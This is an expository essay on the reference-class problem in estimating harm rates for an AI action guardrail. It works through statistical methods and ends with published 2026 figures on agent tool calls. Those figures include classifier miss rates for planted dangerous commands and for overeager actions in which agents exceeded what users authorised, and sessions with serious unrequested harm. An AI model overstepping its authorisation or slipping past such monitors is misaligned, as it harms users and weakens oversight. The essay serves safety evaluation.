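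When this is applied to the deletion, the interval for deletions in general, 3 to 5 percent, drops out because it conflicts with the intervals for both narrower classes. The two narrower classes overlap, but neither contains the other, so h lies in the range that covers both intervals, from 7 to 65 percent. The total probability of harm is then between 3.7 and 8.1 percent. The guardrail's 5 percent threshold falls inside that range, so the guardrail needs another rule to decide whether to allow or block the deletion.

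A small change in the data can also change the answer sharply. If, leaving aside this model's record, the interval for deletions in general had been 8 to 9 percent, it would lie inside the 7 to 65 percent for night-time production deletions. The engineers would then use the tighter interval, and the guardrail would allow the deletion. Had the interval been 6 to 8 percent, a slightly better safety record, the two would conflict, h would be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, and the guardrail would have no clear verdict. Using the tighter interval also overrides the evidence from the ten night-time cases. Three of the ten were harmful, which is nearly seven times as probable if the true rate is 30 percent as if it is 8.5 percent.

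In *The Reference Class*, Kyburg (1983) conceded that with an earlier version of the theory it was hard to be sure whether you had the right class, and offered a new framework for choosing one. In *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (1991) still described conflicting classes, neither of which is a subset of the other, as a problem for the system, and proposed another scheme.

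Can you get a single number for the overlap without any data on it? Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that you often can. Pair each member of one class with each member of the other, and keep only the pairs in which both members turned out the same way. Tonight's deletion paired with itself is bound to be such a pair. If the two classes have rates r₁ and r₂, the share of these pairs in which both members are harmful is

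r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

In Thorn's example, 60 percent of the residents of south-facing flats own a car and 40 percent of third-floor residents do. Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor, and the formula gives him a 50 percent chance of owning a car, which seems reasonable.

For the deletion, with rates of 10 and 30 percent, the formula gives about 4.5 percent, which is lower than either. The formula treats 50 percent as neutral, so two rates below 50 percent reinforce each other as evidence of safety. But both rates are higher than the 4 percent for deletions in general, so compared with that rate they are evidence of harm. The formula ignores the general rate because Thorn gives priority to more specific classes. You could instead treat 4 percent as neutral and assume that the two facts (which model it is, and the time and place) are independent of each other among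 harmful deletions and among harmless ones. The odds for the overlap are then the product of the two classes' odds divided by the general odds, which gives a rate of 53 percent. The deletion would be allowed under the first calculation but blocked under the second. Only data from the overlap could show which was closer, which supports Reichenbach's view.

### Cheng's answer from model selection

The problem matters to lawyers because each side can pick the reference class that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She would want the court to estimate her background risk from women under fifty with no family history of cancer, while the defendant would prefer to use smokers or women on hormone supplements. A company that wants its agent to proceed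 with its task has a similar motive to find a class with a low harm rate.

Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A class that is too narrow is like a curve so flexible that it follows accidents in the data and predicts new points badly, while a class that is too broad is like a curve too stiff to capture a real pattern. Statisticians have criteria that score a model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, and Cheng proposes that courts use them to compare candidate classes.

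The engineers could compare two models for the deletion. The first gives all 2,000 cases the same harm rate. The second gives night-time production deletions their own rate, which fits the data better but adds one more number to estimate. Fit is measured as twice the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, and the second model scores 7.8 points higher. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts 2 points for the extra number, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts the natural logarithm of the number of cases, here 7.6. The separate rate is better under both criteria, though only narrowly under BIC. If only two of the ten night-time deletions had been harmful, with still 80 harmful cases in total, the gain would have been 3.6 points. A separate rate, now 20 percent, would still be better under AIC, but a single rate of 4 percent for all cases would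 be better under BIC.

The method makes some progress by replacing a vague choice of class with a definite choice of criterion. Its main limit, as Cheng acknowledges, is that nobody knows how to find the single best model, and the criteria only compare models already proposed. Cheng thinks this is enough for a court, where two parties each propose a class and the jury only has to decide which is better, but a guardrail has no opposing party with an incentive to propose a class with a higher rate of harm.

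The criteria also assume that people chose the candidates fairly. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* explains that the penalty for complexity can't make up for overfitting if people designed a model after seeing the data, or if they included too many candidates without a positive reason to consider them. Engineers are likely to do the first. They may well have thought of "at night on a production server" because of the three incidents that happened there.

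Franklin, replying to Cheng, prefers feature selection, which means finding the facts about a case that correlate with the outcome and using the class of cases that share all of them. If the model, the hour and the server all matter, that class contains no cases.

### Hájek's argument that other accounts of probability don't escape

The rules so far treat a probability as a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the main rival accounts of probability have reference class problems too. His argument also applies to a Bayesian guardrail, which treats a probability as a degree of belief.

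On the classical account, the probability of harm is the share of equally possible cases in which harm occurs. That share is a half if you divide the outcomes of the deletion into "harmless" and "harmful", but two thirds if you divide them into "harmless", "harmful but recoverable" and "harmful and permanent". On the logical account, probability is the degree to which some evidence supports a statement, so it changes with the evidence used. Its defenders therefore add a requirement to use all the relevant evidence, which Salmon regarded as the counterpart of the rule about homogeneous classes. On the propensity account, probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. This requires specifying what the set-up includes, and Salmon thought that everything written about choosing a class applied to that question after a simple translation.

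Subjectivists take probability to be a person's degree of belief. If any degree of belief is acceptable as long as it is coherent with the person's others, the reference class problem disappears, but only because the account barely constrains what to believe. A guardrail could set h to 0.01 or 0.9 and be coherent either way. If beliefs also have to match known frequencies, the engineers again have to choose which frequency in the table to use. Hájek calls the versions that avoid the problem "no-theory" theories, because they don't make clear why probability should guide decisions. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a related objection in medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat the probability for an individual patient as a degree of belief. Devanesan replies that this does not solve the problem, because the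 doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should shape the belief.

Hájek himself proposes treating conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start from the probability of A and define the probability of A given B as a ratio. Hájek starts from the probability of A given B, so every probability needs a condition. "The probability that this deletion does harm" is then incomplete, like "the distance to Paris". On this view, the 4, 10 and 30 percent in the table are all correct, because each is conditional on a different reference class. Hájek thinks this dissolves what he calls the metaphysical reference class problem, the question of which one is the true probability.

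Hájek concedes that his proposal doesn't solve the remaining epistemological problem of which conditional probability to act on. A guardrail compares one number with one threshold. The h it needs is the probability of harm given the catch-all hypothesis and all its other information about tonight's deletion, and the records contain no data on that probability.

### How many clean cases it takes

The more closely past cases have to resemble the present one, the fewer of them there are. The cost is easiest to see when none of them did any harm. If the true harm rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this to 5 percent, take logarithms, and for small p the solution is very close to

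p = 3/n

If n cases include no harm, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the harm rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Three hundred harmless cases therefore put the upper limit at about 1 percent, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless cases.

Drug regulators rely on the rule. A study of the painkiller methoxyflurane, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver problem, the investigators could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 liver problems in such a group even without the drug, so they added comparison patients. The engineers may need a comparison group too, because servers also lose data on nights when nobody deletes anything. *Systematic reviews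 of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns that "zero events detected" doesn't show that a treatment is harmless.

Drug safety staff also apply the rule to subgroups, where the upper bound rises as the subgroup gets smaller, even if nobody has seen any harm. Suppose the engineers had records of 30,000 unexplained deletions, all of them harmless. The upper bound on h would be 1 in 10,000. If 300 of those took place at night on production servers, the bound for that class would be 1 percent, and if this model carried out 30 of the 300, it would be 10 percent, a thousand times the first bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes a similar paradox, in which the rule makes some side effects nobody has observed seem more frequent than they are. A guardrail that used the upper bound as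 h would become more cautious every time somebody described the action in more detail.

How much this matters depends on the threshold and on u. For tonight's deletion, h only has to be below 24 percent, and eleven clean cases from the right class would be enough to show that. A guardrail with a strict threshold might need h to be below 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 clean cases to show. If the true explanation is missing from the list for one action in a hundred, collecting that many cases would mean investigating three million actions.

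### Blending a narrow class with a broad one

Statisticians often refuse to choose between a small, relevant class and a large, less relevant one. They use partial pooling, which pulls the rate for the narrow class towards the rate for the broad one, and pulls harder the fewer cases the narrow class has. If k of the n cases in the narrow class were harmful and the broad class has rate m, a simple version is

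h = (k + Km) / (n + K)

The constant K has the same effect as adding K imaginary cases with the broad class's rate of harm. The broad rate therefore affects the estimate a great deal when data are scarce, and less as cases accumulate. With K set to 20, the estimate for the ten night-time production deletions is (3 + 0.8)/30, or 12.7 percent, well below their own rate of 30 percent. If there were 300 such deletions and 90 had done harm, the same K would give 28.4 percent.

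K should depend on how much harm rates differ between narrow classes. In the standard model behind the formula, these rates follow a beta distribution with mean m and variance m(1 − m)/(K + 1). Suppose the engineers look at similar classes, such as weekend deletions on test servers, and find that their rates typically differ from 4 percent by about 4 percentage points. Then K is 23, h is 11.9 percent and the guardrail allows the deletion. If the typical difference is 12 points, K is about 1.7, h is 26 percent and the guardrail blocks it.

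The spread should be estimated from the kinds of classes engineers choose, not from arbitrary subsets of the 2,000 deletions. Engineers single out production servers because they suspect that something about those servers causes harm, and classes chosen this way differ from one another much more than large random subsets, which all have nearly the same rate as the whole. For a subset of 1,000 drawn at random from a much bigger population, the typical difference would be only 0.6 points and K would be about 1,000, so the ten night-time cases would hardly move the estimate.

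The method also assumes that the narrow classes are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint probability unchanged. Before looking at the counts, the engineers must have no reason to expect a higher rate in one class than in another. They do have a reason to expect a higher rate for production servers, because mistakes there affect customers. They could pool only with other production classes, which is sensible, but then they have to choose a reference class for the classes, and that choice will affect m and K. I still expect a blend to do better than either extreme in most cases, since it uses the ten relevant cases without giving them the weight of ten thousand.

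### Consistency across many groups

Roth and Tolbert distinguish two problems that are usually both called the reference class problem. The individual problem concerns a single prediction, and they consider it unsolved. They argue that machine learning does not avoid it, because training a predictive model amounts to finding groupings automatically, and equally accurate neural networks often disagree about the same case. The problem "at scale" concerns a model that makes predictions for a whole population, and they think data can help much more with this one.

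They start with a check on averages. A predictor is consistent with a group if its average predicted harm there matches the share of cases that turned out harmful, within some tolerance ε. A predictor that passes this check for every group on a list is "multicalibrated", even if the groups overlap. So nobody has to choose among the rates of 4 percent for all deletions, 10 percent for this model's and 30 percent for those at night on production servers, because a single predictor can match all three.

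When a model fails on a group, Roth and Tolbert use a correction from earlier work on algorithmic fairness. Suppose a model predicts that 10 percent of a group of actions will be harmful, and 28 percent are. Adding 18 percentage points to each prediction in the group lowers the model's average squared error there by 0.18², or about 0.03. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

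Two models might pass every check on the list and still disagree about many cases. Their disagreement then defines two new groups to check: the cases where model A's prediction exceeds model B's by more than ε, and the cases where B's exceeds A's by more than ε. If the models disagree often, at least one of these groups is large. Within that group, their average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one average is off from the actual harm rate by more than ε/2. The outcomes show which model is wrong, and correcting it makes it more accurate. The process repeats until the two models nearly agree on nearly all cases.

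In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, the models' predictions end up within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 percent of cases. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points, no matter how many facts the records contain about each case.

This may help little with unexplained cases, because they could all fall in the remaining 5 percent. If one action in a hundred is unexplained, two models could satisfy the guarantee and still disagree completely about every unexplained action. Tightening the tolerance to 1 percent raises the data requirement to around 9.5 million cases by the same formula. The engineers could instead run the procedure on unexplained cases alone, but they would need about 34,000 and have only 2,000.

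The cases must also come from the same source as the ones the guardrail will handle later, which is doubtful for requests of a new kind. The groups must also be ones the guardrail can identify in advance. "u is above 0.05" qualifies, since a model's own output may define a group, but "the true explanation is missing" does not. The engineers could check whether the guardrail's harm estimates for actions with u above 0.05 are right on average, and raise or lower them if not. With a few thousand outcomes, this would usefully test the product uh across the group, but it would not show whether the rate for tonight's deletion is 4 percent or 53 percent.

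## Averaging over past cases or over past explanations

Agreeing on a reference class still doesn't settle the catch-all harm rate h, because there is more than one way to average over the cases in it. Suppose the engineers deciding about the clinic's update script obtain a log of 1,000,000 actions by agents like theirs. Investigators have found the true explanation of every action. There are 200 different explanations in all, such as "the script changes a date format" and "the script overwrites a table that another program is using". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each explanation either always leads to harm or never does. Twenty of the 200 are harmful, and those 20 cover 200 actions. (The log is invented.)

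The action-weighted rate, which counts an explanation once for every action it covers, is 0.02 percent (200 harmful actions in 1,000,000). The explanation-weighted rate, which counts each explanation once, is 10 percent (20 harmful explanations in 200). The rates differ by a factor of 500 because a harmful explanation covers 10 actions on average and a harmless one covers about 5,550.

The guardrail allows the update script at the action-weighted rate and blocks it at the explanation-weighted rate, because its decision changes at an h of 1.8 percent, which lies between the two rates. A report could honestly call either one "the average harm rate".

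### Which count fits the catch-all

The rate h applies only when the true explanation is missing from the guardrail's list, and common explanations are the most likely to be on that list. An explanation that covers 300,000 harmless actions greatly lowers the action-weighted rate, but once it is on the list, those actions are poor evidence about the catch-all.

Linguists face the same choice when they build a program that learns word endings. The program can count every occurrence of a word or count each distinct word once. The most common English verbs are often irregular ("went", "said"), so a program that counts occurrences will give irregular forms too much weight. Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2011), in *Producing Power-Law Distributions and Damping Word Frequencies with Two-Stage Language Models*, warn that such a program is likely to miss the regular patterns behind infrequent words,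 which make up most of the words it has not yet encountered. Their model has a generator, which produces vocabulary, and an adaptor, which determines how often each item recurs. They estimate the generator only from the words it is responsible for and leave out the repeats.

A Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that sorts cases into categories without fixing their number in advance, applies the same idea to categories of any kind. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) explains it with a restaurant that has infinitely many tables. For the clinic, each customer is an action and each table is an explanation. After n actions, the next one joins an explanation that already covers m actions with probability m/(n + α), and starts a new explanation with probability α/(n + α). The constant α determines how readily new explanations appear.

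When an action starts a new table, the model draws the properties of the new explanation, including whether it is harmful, from a "base distribution". Later actions at the table share those properties. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) describes the same step for a related model, in which only the first customer at a table triggers a draw.

Let q be the probability that a draw from the base distribution is harmful. The engineers don't know q, but the log contains 200 draws, one for each explanation, and 20 of them were harmful. The probability of the log therefore depends on q only through

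q²⁰(1 − q)¹⁸⁰

which is largest when q is 20/200, or 10 percent. The other actions joined tables that already existed, and the probability of joining a table doesn't involve q. If the engineers began by treating every value of q as equally likely, their estimate is 21/202, or 10.4 percent. The next new explanation will come from the same base distribution, so this is also the model's value for h.

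The argument assumes that the number of actions an explanation covers is unrelated to whether it is harmful. This is false in the log, where harmless explanations are about 555 times as common as harmful ones. If rare explanations are more often harmful, then explanations nobody has seen yet, which are mostly rare too, will be more dangerous than the known ones taken together. In a real example from genomics, genetic variants that appear only once or twice in a sample are often associated with disease, according to *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022). The engineers therefore have a reason to look at the rare explanations separately.

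### The Good–Turing estimate

Explanations that occur exactly once in a log are called singletons. *A New Estimator for the Number of Species in a Population* (2008) explains why they help in estimating what has not been seen. A species seen several times already has a fairly stable frequency, but species seen only once are likely to be random representatives of the unseen ones. I. J. Good published an estimate based on singletons in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on wartime codes. The probability that the next case belongs to an unseen category is about N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of singletons and N is the number of cases.

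*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives a small example in which a language model is asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Eight answers name Saudi Arabia, two name Iran, two name Kuwait, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq get one each. Three of the 15 answers are singletons, meaning they appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next answer will be new is 20 percent. The example sets the true chance at 21 percent.

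Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive the estimate by leaving out each case in turn. The engineers would set aside one action, check whether its explanation occurs among the other 999,999, put it back, and repeat this for every action. The explanation is absent only if it is a singleton, so this happens in N₁ of the N checks. Each check is like seeing one more action after 999,999 others. If the actions are independent draws from a fixed source, any of them could have come last, so the share of checks in which the explanation is absent estimates the probability that a new action has an unseen explanation.

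The algebra is short. Let sⱼ be the probability that an action from the source has explanation j. That explanation occurs exactly once in N actions with probability Nsⱼ(1 − sⱼ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding these up over all explanations and dividing by N gives

E[N₁]/N = Σ sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)ᴺ⁻¹

where E[N₁] is the expected number of singletons. Each term on the right is the probability that N − 1 actions all miss explanation j and the next action has it. Their sum is therefore the average probability of meeting a new explanation after N − 1 actions. Using it for the next action after all N is a very slight approximation.

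Now count only the singletons whose one action did harm. If explanation j leads to harm with probability gⱼ, each term in the sum gains a factor of gⱼ. Dividing the harmful count by the full count cancels N and leaves

h ≈ (harmful singletons) / (all singletons)

This ratio estimates the sum w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … that made the catch-all intractable for Salmon, with each weight equal to an explanation's share of the unseen probability. Nobody has to form the missing hypotheses or choose the weights. The method also works for explanations that lead to harm only some of the time, so we no longer need the simplifying assumption about the log. It still assumes that the guardrail represents every explanation in the log and no others. Chatterjee and colleagues' theorem supports this extension because it covers any rule, such as "has an unseen explanation and does harm", that ignores the order of the cases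 and hardly changes when you delete one or two of them.

Suppose 40 of the log's 200 explanations are singletons and 6 of those are harmful. Then h is 6/40, or 15 percent. At that value, the probability of harm for the update script is 0.0076, and the guardrail blocks it. If you treat the singletons as 40 independent draws, the 95 percent confidence interval for h runs from about 6 to 30 percent, and the guardrail would block the script at any value in that range.

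The singletons also test how well the Dirichlet process fits the log. To produce 200 explanations from a million actions, the process needs an α of about 18, and we would then expect about 18 singletons, but the log has 40. The Pitman–Yor process, which Goldwater and colleagues use, allows for more rare categories and would fit better. However, it also draws each table's properties without regard to the table's size, so its estimate of h would still be about 10 percent.

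### What the estimate assumes, and why N₁/N is not u

Actions in a log are seldom independent. If an agent retries every action that fails, a harmful explanation may always appear at least twice, which would leave no harmful singletons and make h zero. Repairs have the opposite effect. Engineers may fix a harmful fault after it first appears but leave a harmless oddity to recur, which makes harmful explanations overrepresented among the singletons. Counting each run of retries as one case removes most of the error they cause, but the error from repairs is harder to correct because nobody knows how often a repaired fault would have recurred.

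Even with perfect sampling, the general accuracy guarantee is weak for rare events. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the average squared error of N₁/N is at most 5/(N − 2), whatever the source. For a million actions, this allows a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, which is far larger than the estimate itself, 40 in a million or 0.004 percent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen probability can be consistent for every source, where consistent means that the error becomes small relative to the probability being estimated. This matters for h, which is a ratio of two such small quantities.

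For the update script, u is 5 percent even though N₁/N is 0.004 percent, because N₁/N is an average over everything the source produces, most of it routine, while u concerns one script and takes account of how badly the evidence fits the guardrail's hypotheses. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Blind-Spot Mass* between the share of a whole distribution that a system's data barely cover and an anomaly score for a single input. An engineer who used N₁/N in place of u would get a harm probability of about 0.000106 and allow the script, even with h at 15 percent.

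*Forking* (2026), a paper on the text that can follow a given passage, warns that the identity for singletons holds only for one fixed context, and that combining contexts also requires a model of how often each one occurs. An average over booking systems, payroll jobs and file deletions won't give the chance of a new explanation for a booking system alone.

The two quantities can still be used to check each other. If the guardrail gave every action a u of 5 percent, it would be predicting 50,000 missing explanations per million actions. If investigators found only a few dozen in a log of a million actions, that would show that its u was far too high on average. The comparison is only approximate, because a guardrail can omit an explanation that is in the log or include one that has never occurred.

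*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds a related quantity for coding agents, the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The guarantee holds even if developers check the bound after every session and stop when they like it. In a test that sampled repeatedly from about 5,000 real sessions, the true probability fell from around 15 percent to below 10 percent over 3,000 draws, so new failures were still common after a lot of testing. But this is the probability that the next session is both new and a failure, which corresponds to the harmful singletons alone. Calculating h would also require a count of the new explanations that turned out to be harmless.

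### Cases that were unexplained at first

The most direct reference class for h is past cases that investigators eventually explained, where the true explanation was missing from the guardrail's list when the case arrived. The share of these cases that did harm estimates h without inference from singletons.

This class gives the explanation-weighted rate if the guardrail adds each explanation to its list as soon as the first case is over. Starting with an empty list, such a guardrail would meet 200 unexplained cases over the million logged actions, one for each explanation, and 20 would do harm. If it took months to add an explanation, further cases with the same explanation would also arrive unexplained, and all of them should count. A missing explanation that recurs every day makes up a large part of what the catch-all currently contains. The best response is to add it to the list, after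 which past cases of that kind no longer bear on h.

Measuring the rate requires a log of the guardrail's list as it stood when each action arrived, the evidence the guardrail had, and the value of u. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the list afterwards, because a known explanation tends to look obvious in hindsight. Li and colleagues apply the same rule when they define a new failure, comparing each failure only with earlier ones. The log also needs to include the outcome, how long anyone watched for delayed harm, the explanation eventually found, and whether the guardrail blocked the action. Real logs often lack some of this information.

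Each record should also include the reason someone investigated the case. Suppose the true explanation was missing in 1,000 cases, of which 50 did harm. Investigators examine all 50 but only one in ten of the 950 harmless cases. Their records will then contain 50 harmful cases and 95 harmless ones, so h will appear to be 34 percent when it is 5 percent. If they picked the harmless cases at random and recorded the one-in-ten chance, they can count each of the 95 as ten cases and recover the 5 percent. The random checks must include actions the guardrail appeared to explain correctly, because a wrong explanation often does no harm and goes unnoticed.

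Li and colleagues use random audits in a similar way to correct an AI system's cheap but imperfect failure labels. With a one-in-ten audit rate, they needed 896 verified labels on average to show that the probability of a new failure was below 10 percent. Verifying every session took 3,045 labels, but the audit method required running 8,943 sessions. It also requires every real failure to have some chance of being audited. If a type of incident always destroys the records needed to explain it, no weighting can account for those cases.

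Cases that investigators tried and failed to explain need separate treatment. Suppose they confirm that the explanation was missing in 80 cases, 8 of them harmful, and can't resolve another 20, 6 of them harmful. The confirmed cases give a rate of 10 percent. If all the harmless unresolved cases belong in the class and none of the harmful ones do, the rate is 8 in 94, or 8.5 percent. If only the harmful ones belong, it is 14 in 86, or 16.3 percent. Reporting this range is more honest than dropping the 20 cases, especially since the cases that are hardest to explain may be the most similar to the catch-all.

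### Can anyone count explanations?

The explanation-weighted rate depends on what counts as one explanation. Two engineers could agree on every fact in the log and still divide it differently. One might group the harmful explanations into three broad kinds of damage, while the other separates them by the program affected.

| How the engineers divide the log | Harmful explanations | All explanations | h | Verdict on the script |
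|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge harmful ones by kind of damage | 3 | 183 | 1.6% | Allow |
| As first logged | 20 | 200 | 10% | Block |
| Split harmful ones by program affected | 100 | 280 | 36% | Block |
| Give every action its own explanation | 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | Allow |

In the last row, the explanation-weighted rate becomes the action-weighted rate. Every explanation is also a singleton, so the Good–Turing ratio for h is 0.02 percent as well, while N₁/N rises to 1. Counting by action therefore has the advantage that nobody can change the result by redrawing categories, but it does this by treating a million routine actions as a million separate discoveries.

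The problem also arises with real data. Pal and colleagues divided the same motion-sensor recordings into 14 states by activity, then 44 by adding the sensor's tilt, then 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Their estimate of how much behaviour the data barely covered rose as the states became finer. Li and colleagues obtained 538 failure categories from one automated grouping of coding sessions and 451 from another.

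A fixed rule can limit this freedom. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place for earlier failures would not address it. This suits developers looking for faults to repair, but h also depends on harmless explanations, which need no fix. A rule closer to the guardrail's purpose would treat two cases as having the same explanation if adding the hypothesis formed for the first would have let the guardrail compute a harm probability for the second. The engineers could test this by adding the hypothesis and running the guardrail on the second case. They should choose the rule before they see which cases did harm, since otherwise they could merge or split explanations until the script passed.

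Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, raise a more basic doubt about whether theories form a population with a usable base rate. They criticise both the argument that successful theories are probably true, because their success would otherwise be a miracle, and the argument that they are probably false, because many successful theories of the past were false. They compare the first argument to a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, only about 1 in 51 of those who test positive is ill. Likewise, even if success is a good test for truth, you can conclude little from it about a theory's chance of being true unless you know how common true theories are.

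They doubt that anyone can find this out, because they think there is probably no neutral way to count past theories. They ask, "how many theories of Newtonian mechanics were there?" They also object to treating theories as balls in an urn. Sampling past theories is like moving half the balls to a second urn and drawing only from that one. The draws are informative about the remaining balls only if both urns contain the same mixture.

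One reply is that the critics have chosen the wrong population. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realists make a claim only about a restricted group of well-established theories, not about current theories in general. The engineers similarly restrict their class to cases that were unexplained at first. This excludes many irrelevant cases, but they still have to measure the rate in the smaller class.

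Magnus and Callender's own example provides a better reply for the guardrail. Doctors can learn how common the disease is because infected people eventually develop symptoms. Magnus and Callender note that true theories show no further symptoms. They accept statistical arguments where independent evidence can supply the base rate, as when particle physicists use separately tested theories to predict how often background events will mimic a new particle. Harm is more like the disease, because a wiped database usually comes to light. The engineers can count such events without settling whether any explanation is true in a philosopher's sense. They do need to know that the guardrail's list lacked the right explanation in each case, but an investigation can often establish that.

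The objection about the second urn remains, because no rule for counting past explanations can show that future ones will have the same mixture. The engineers can test this only on later cases, by fixing their counting rule and their value of h and then waiting for new cases whose explanations were missing from the guardrail's list when the case arrived. The saved lists determine which cases qualify, so the same cases can test every row of the table. Suppose that 7 of the next 50 do harm. That result is nearly 7,000 times as probable if h is 10 percent as if it is 1.6 percent, and about 260 times as probable as if it is 36 percent. It does little to distinguish 10 percent from the Good–Turing figure of 15 percent, which makes the result about 1.5 times as probable as 10 percent does. At 40 new explanations per million actions, collecting those 50 cases would take at least another 1.25 million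 actions.

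## What records of AI actions and incidents can supply

Developers published many figures about agents' behaviour in 2026, but none of those below isolates actions whose explanation the guardrail does not represent, as an estimate of the catch-all harm rate h requires. The clinic's engineers might still use one of these figures as h, and would then block the update script if the figure is above 1.8 percent and allow it if the figure is below.

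### Published rates for agent actions

Most of the usable figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. Two other Anthropic reports cover auto mode, a setting in the coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the classifier's error rates, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. The last row of the table is a monitoring result that Anthropic published in September 2026.

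| What the figure measures | Count | Rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | About 8,000 of 998,481 | 0.8% | February 2026 |
| Ordinary staff tool calls that the classifier blocked | About 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | Before August 2026 |
| Real overeager actions that the classifier allowed | About 9 of 52 | 17% | Before August 2026 |
| Planted dangerous commands that the classifier allowed | 116 of 1,053 | 11% | August 2026 |
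| The same commands, approved by human testers | 910 of 1,053 | 86% | August 2026 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm, manual approval | Not given | 6.3% | August 2026 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm, auto mode | Not given | 2.4% | August 2026 |
| Monitored completions with one kind of unwanted action | Not given | Under 0.01% | September 2026 |

The first row measures irreversibility, not harm. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most such emails are harmless. A clinic can still lose a morning of appointments to a reversible change in a booking table before anyone restores it. Claude assigned the labels and could not distinguish real work from tests. Long coding jobs also count for more than short tasks because each step is a separate call.

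The 17 percent is the share of overeager actions that the classifier missed. In these actions, the agent tried to help by doing more than the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. As with Magnus and Callender's disease test, error rates alone don't show how common the harm is. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, and a classifier missed 17 percent of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4 percent of safe ones, only about 2 percent of the actions it blocked would be dangerous. If 1 in 100 were dangerous, about 68 percent of the blocked actions would be.

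An error rate also depends on the test set. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81 percent. The test used 128 scenarios built from four maintenance tasks, and varied how specific the instructions were and how far the damage could spread. Auto mode allows certain kinds of actions without sending them to the classifier, but the miss rate was 70 percent even among the actions the classifier checked. These figures are less reliable than Anthropic's, because the account is secondhand and a Claude model assigned the labels with some human checking. Anthropic warns that a 7 percent miss rate measured on synthetic attacks does not apply to real traffic.

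The comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to a harm rate. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 for severity, and counted those with harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. But it graded only sessions that a safety pipeline had already flagged. If the pipeline had flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 4 percent of auto mode sessions, the rates across all sessions would be 0.063 and 0.096 percent, and manual approval would look safer. (Those two shares are invented.)

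Using the auto mode rate of 2.4 percent as h would block the update script, while using the rate for monitored completions would allow it. The resemblance between flagged sessions and unexplained actions is a weak reason to prefer 2.4 percent. The engineers might argue that something about both looked wrong, but a session can look wrong for reasons the guardrail understands.

### Incident databases and the missing denominator

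The AI Incident Database is a public collection of more than a thousand incidents, compiled by volunteers and editors largely from news reports. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news articles, and it accepts that these are only a subset of the world's incidents. Neither collection can supply a harm rate, because neither counts the routine actions that go well, such as an agent updating a booking system without a problem.

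The number of incidents in a database is roughly

N = U × p × r

where U is the number of uses, p is the probability that a use does harm, and r is the probability that a harmful use leads to a report. Take a year with 300 reports and a billion uses. If one harmful use in ten leads to a report, p is 3 in a million. If only one in a thousand does, p is 3 in 10,000. A doubling of reports from one year to the next could mean that AI became more dangerous, but it could also mean that people used it twice as much or that journalists paid more attention.

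Some kinds of harm are also reported more often than others. A fake video of a politician is likely to make the news, while a small clinic that loses a day's bookings will probably restore its backup and tell nobody. This difference distorts comparisons between kinds of harm in a database, as well as the total. If r is a hundred times higher for fake videos, equal numbers of reports would imply a hundred times as many incidents of lost bookings as of fake videos.

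Estimating h also requires records of harmless actions that the guardrail could not explain. Incident databases leave these out by design, so the harm rate among their records is close to 100 percent, whatever the rate outside. The AI Incident Database also accepts near misses, but those are still events that alarmed somebody. The databases are more useful for reducing u, since an engineer who reads about a script that overwrote a table can add that possibility to the guardrail's list of hypotheses.

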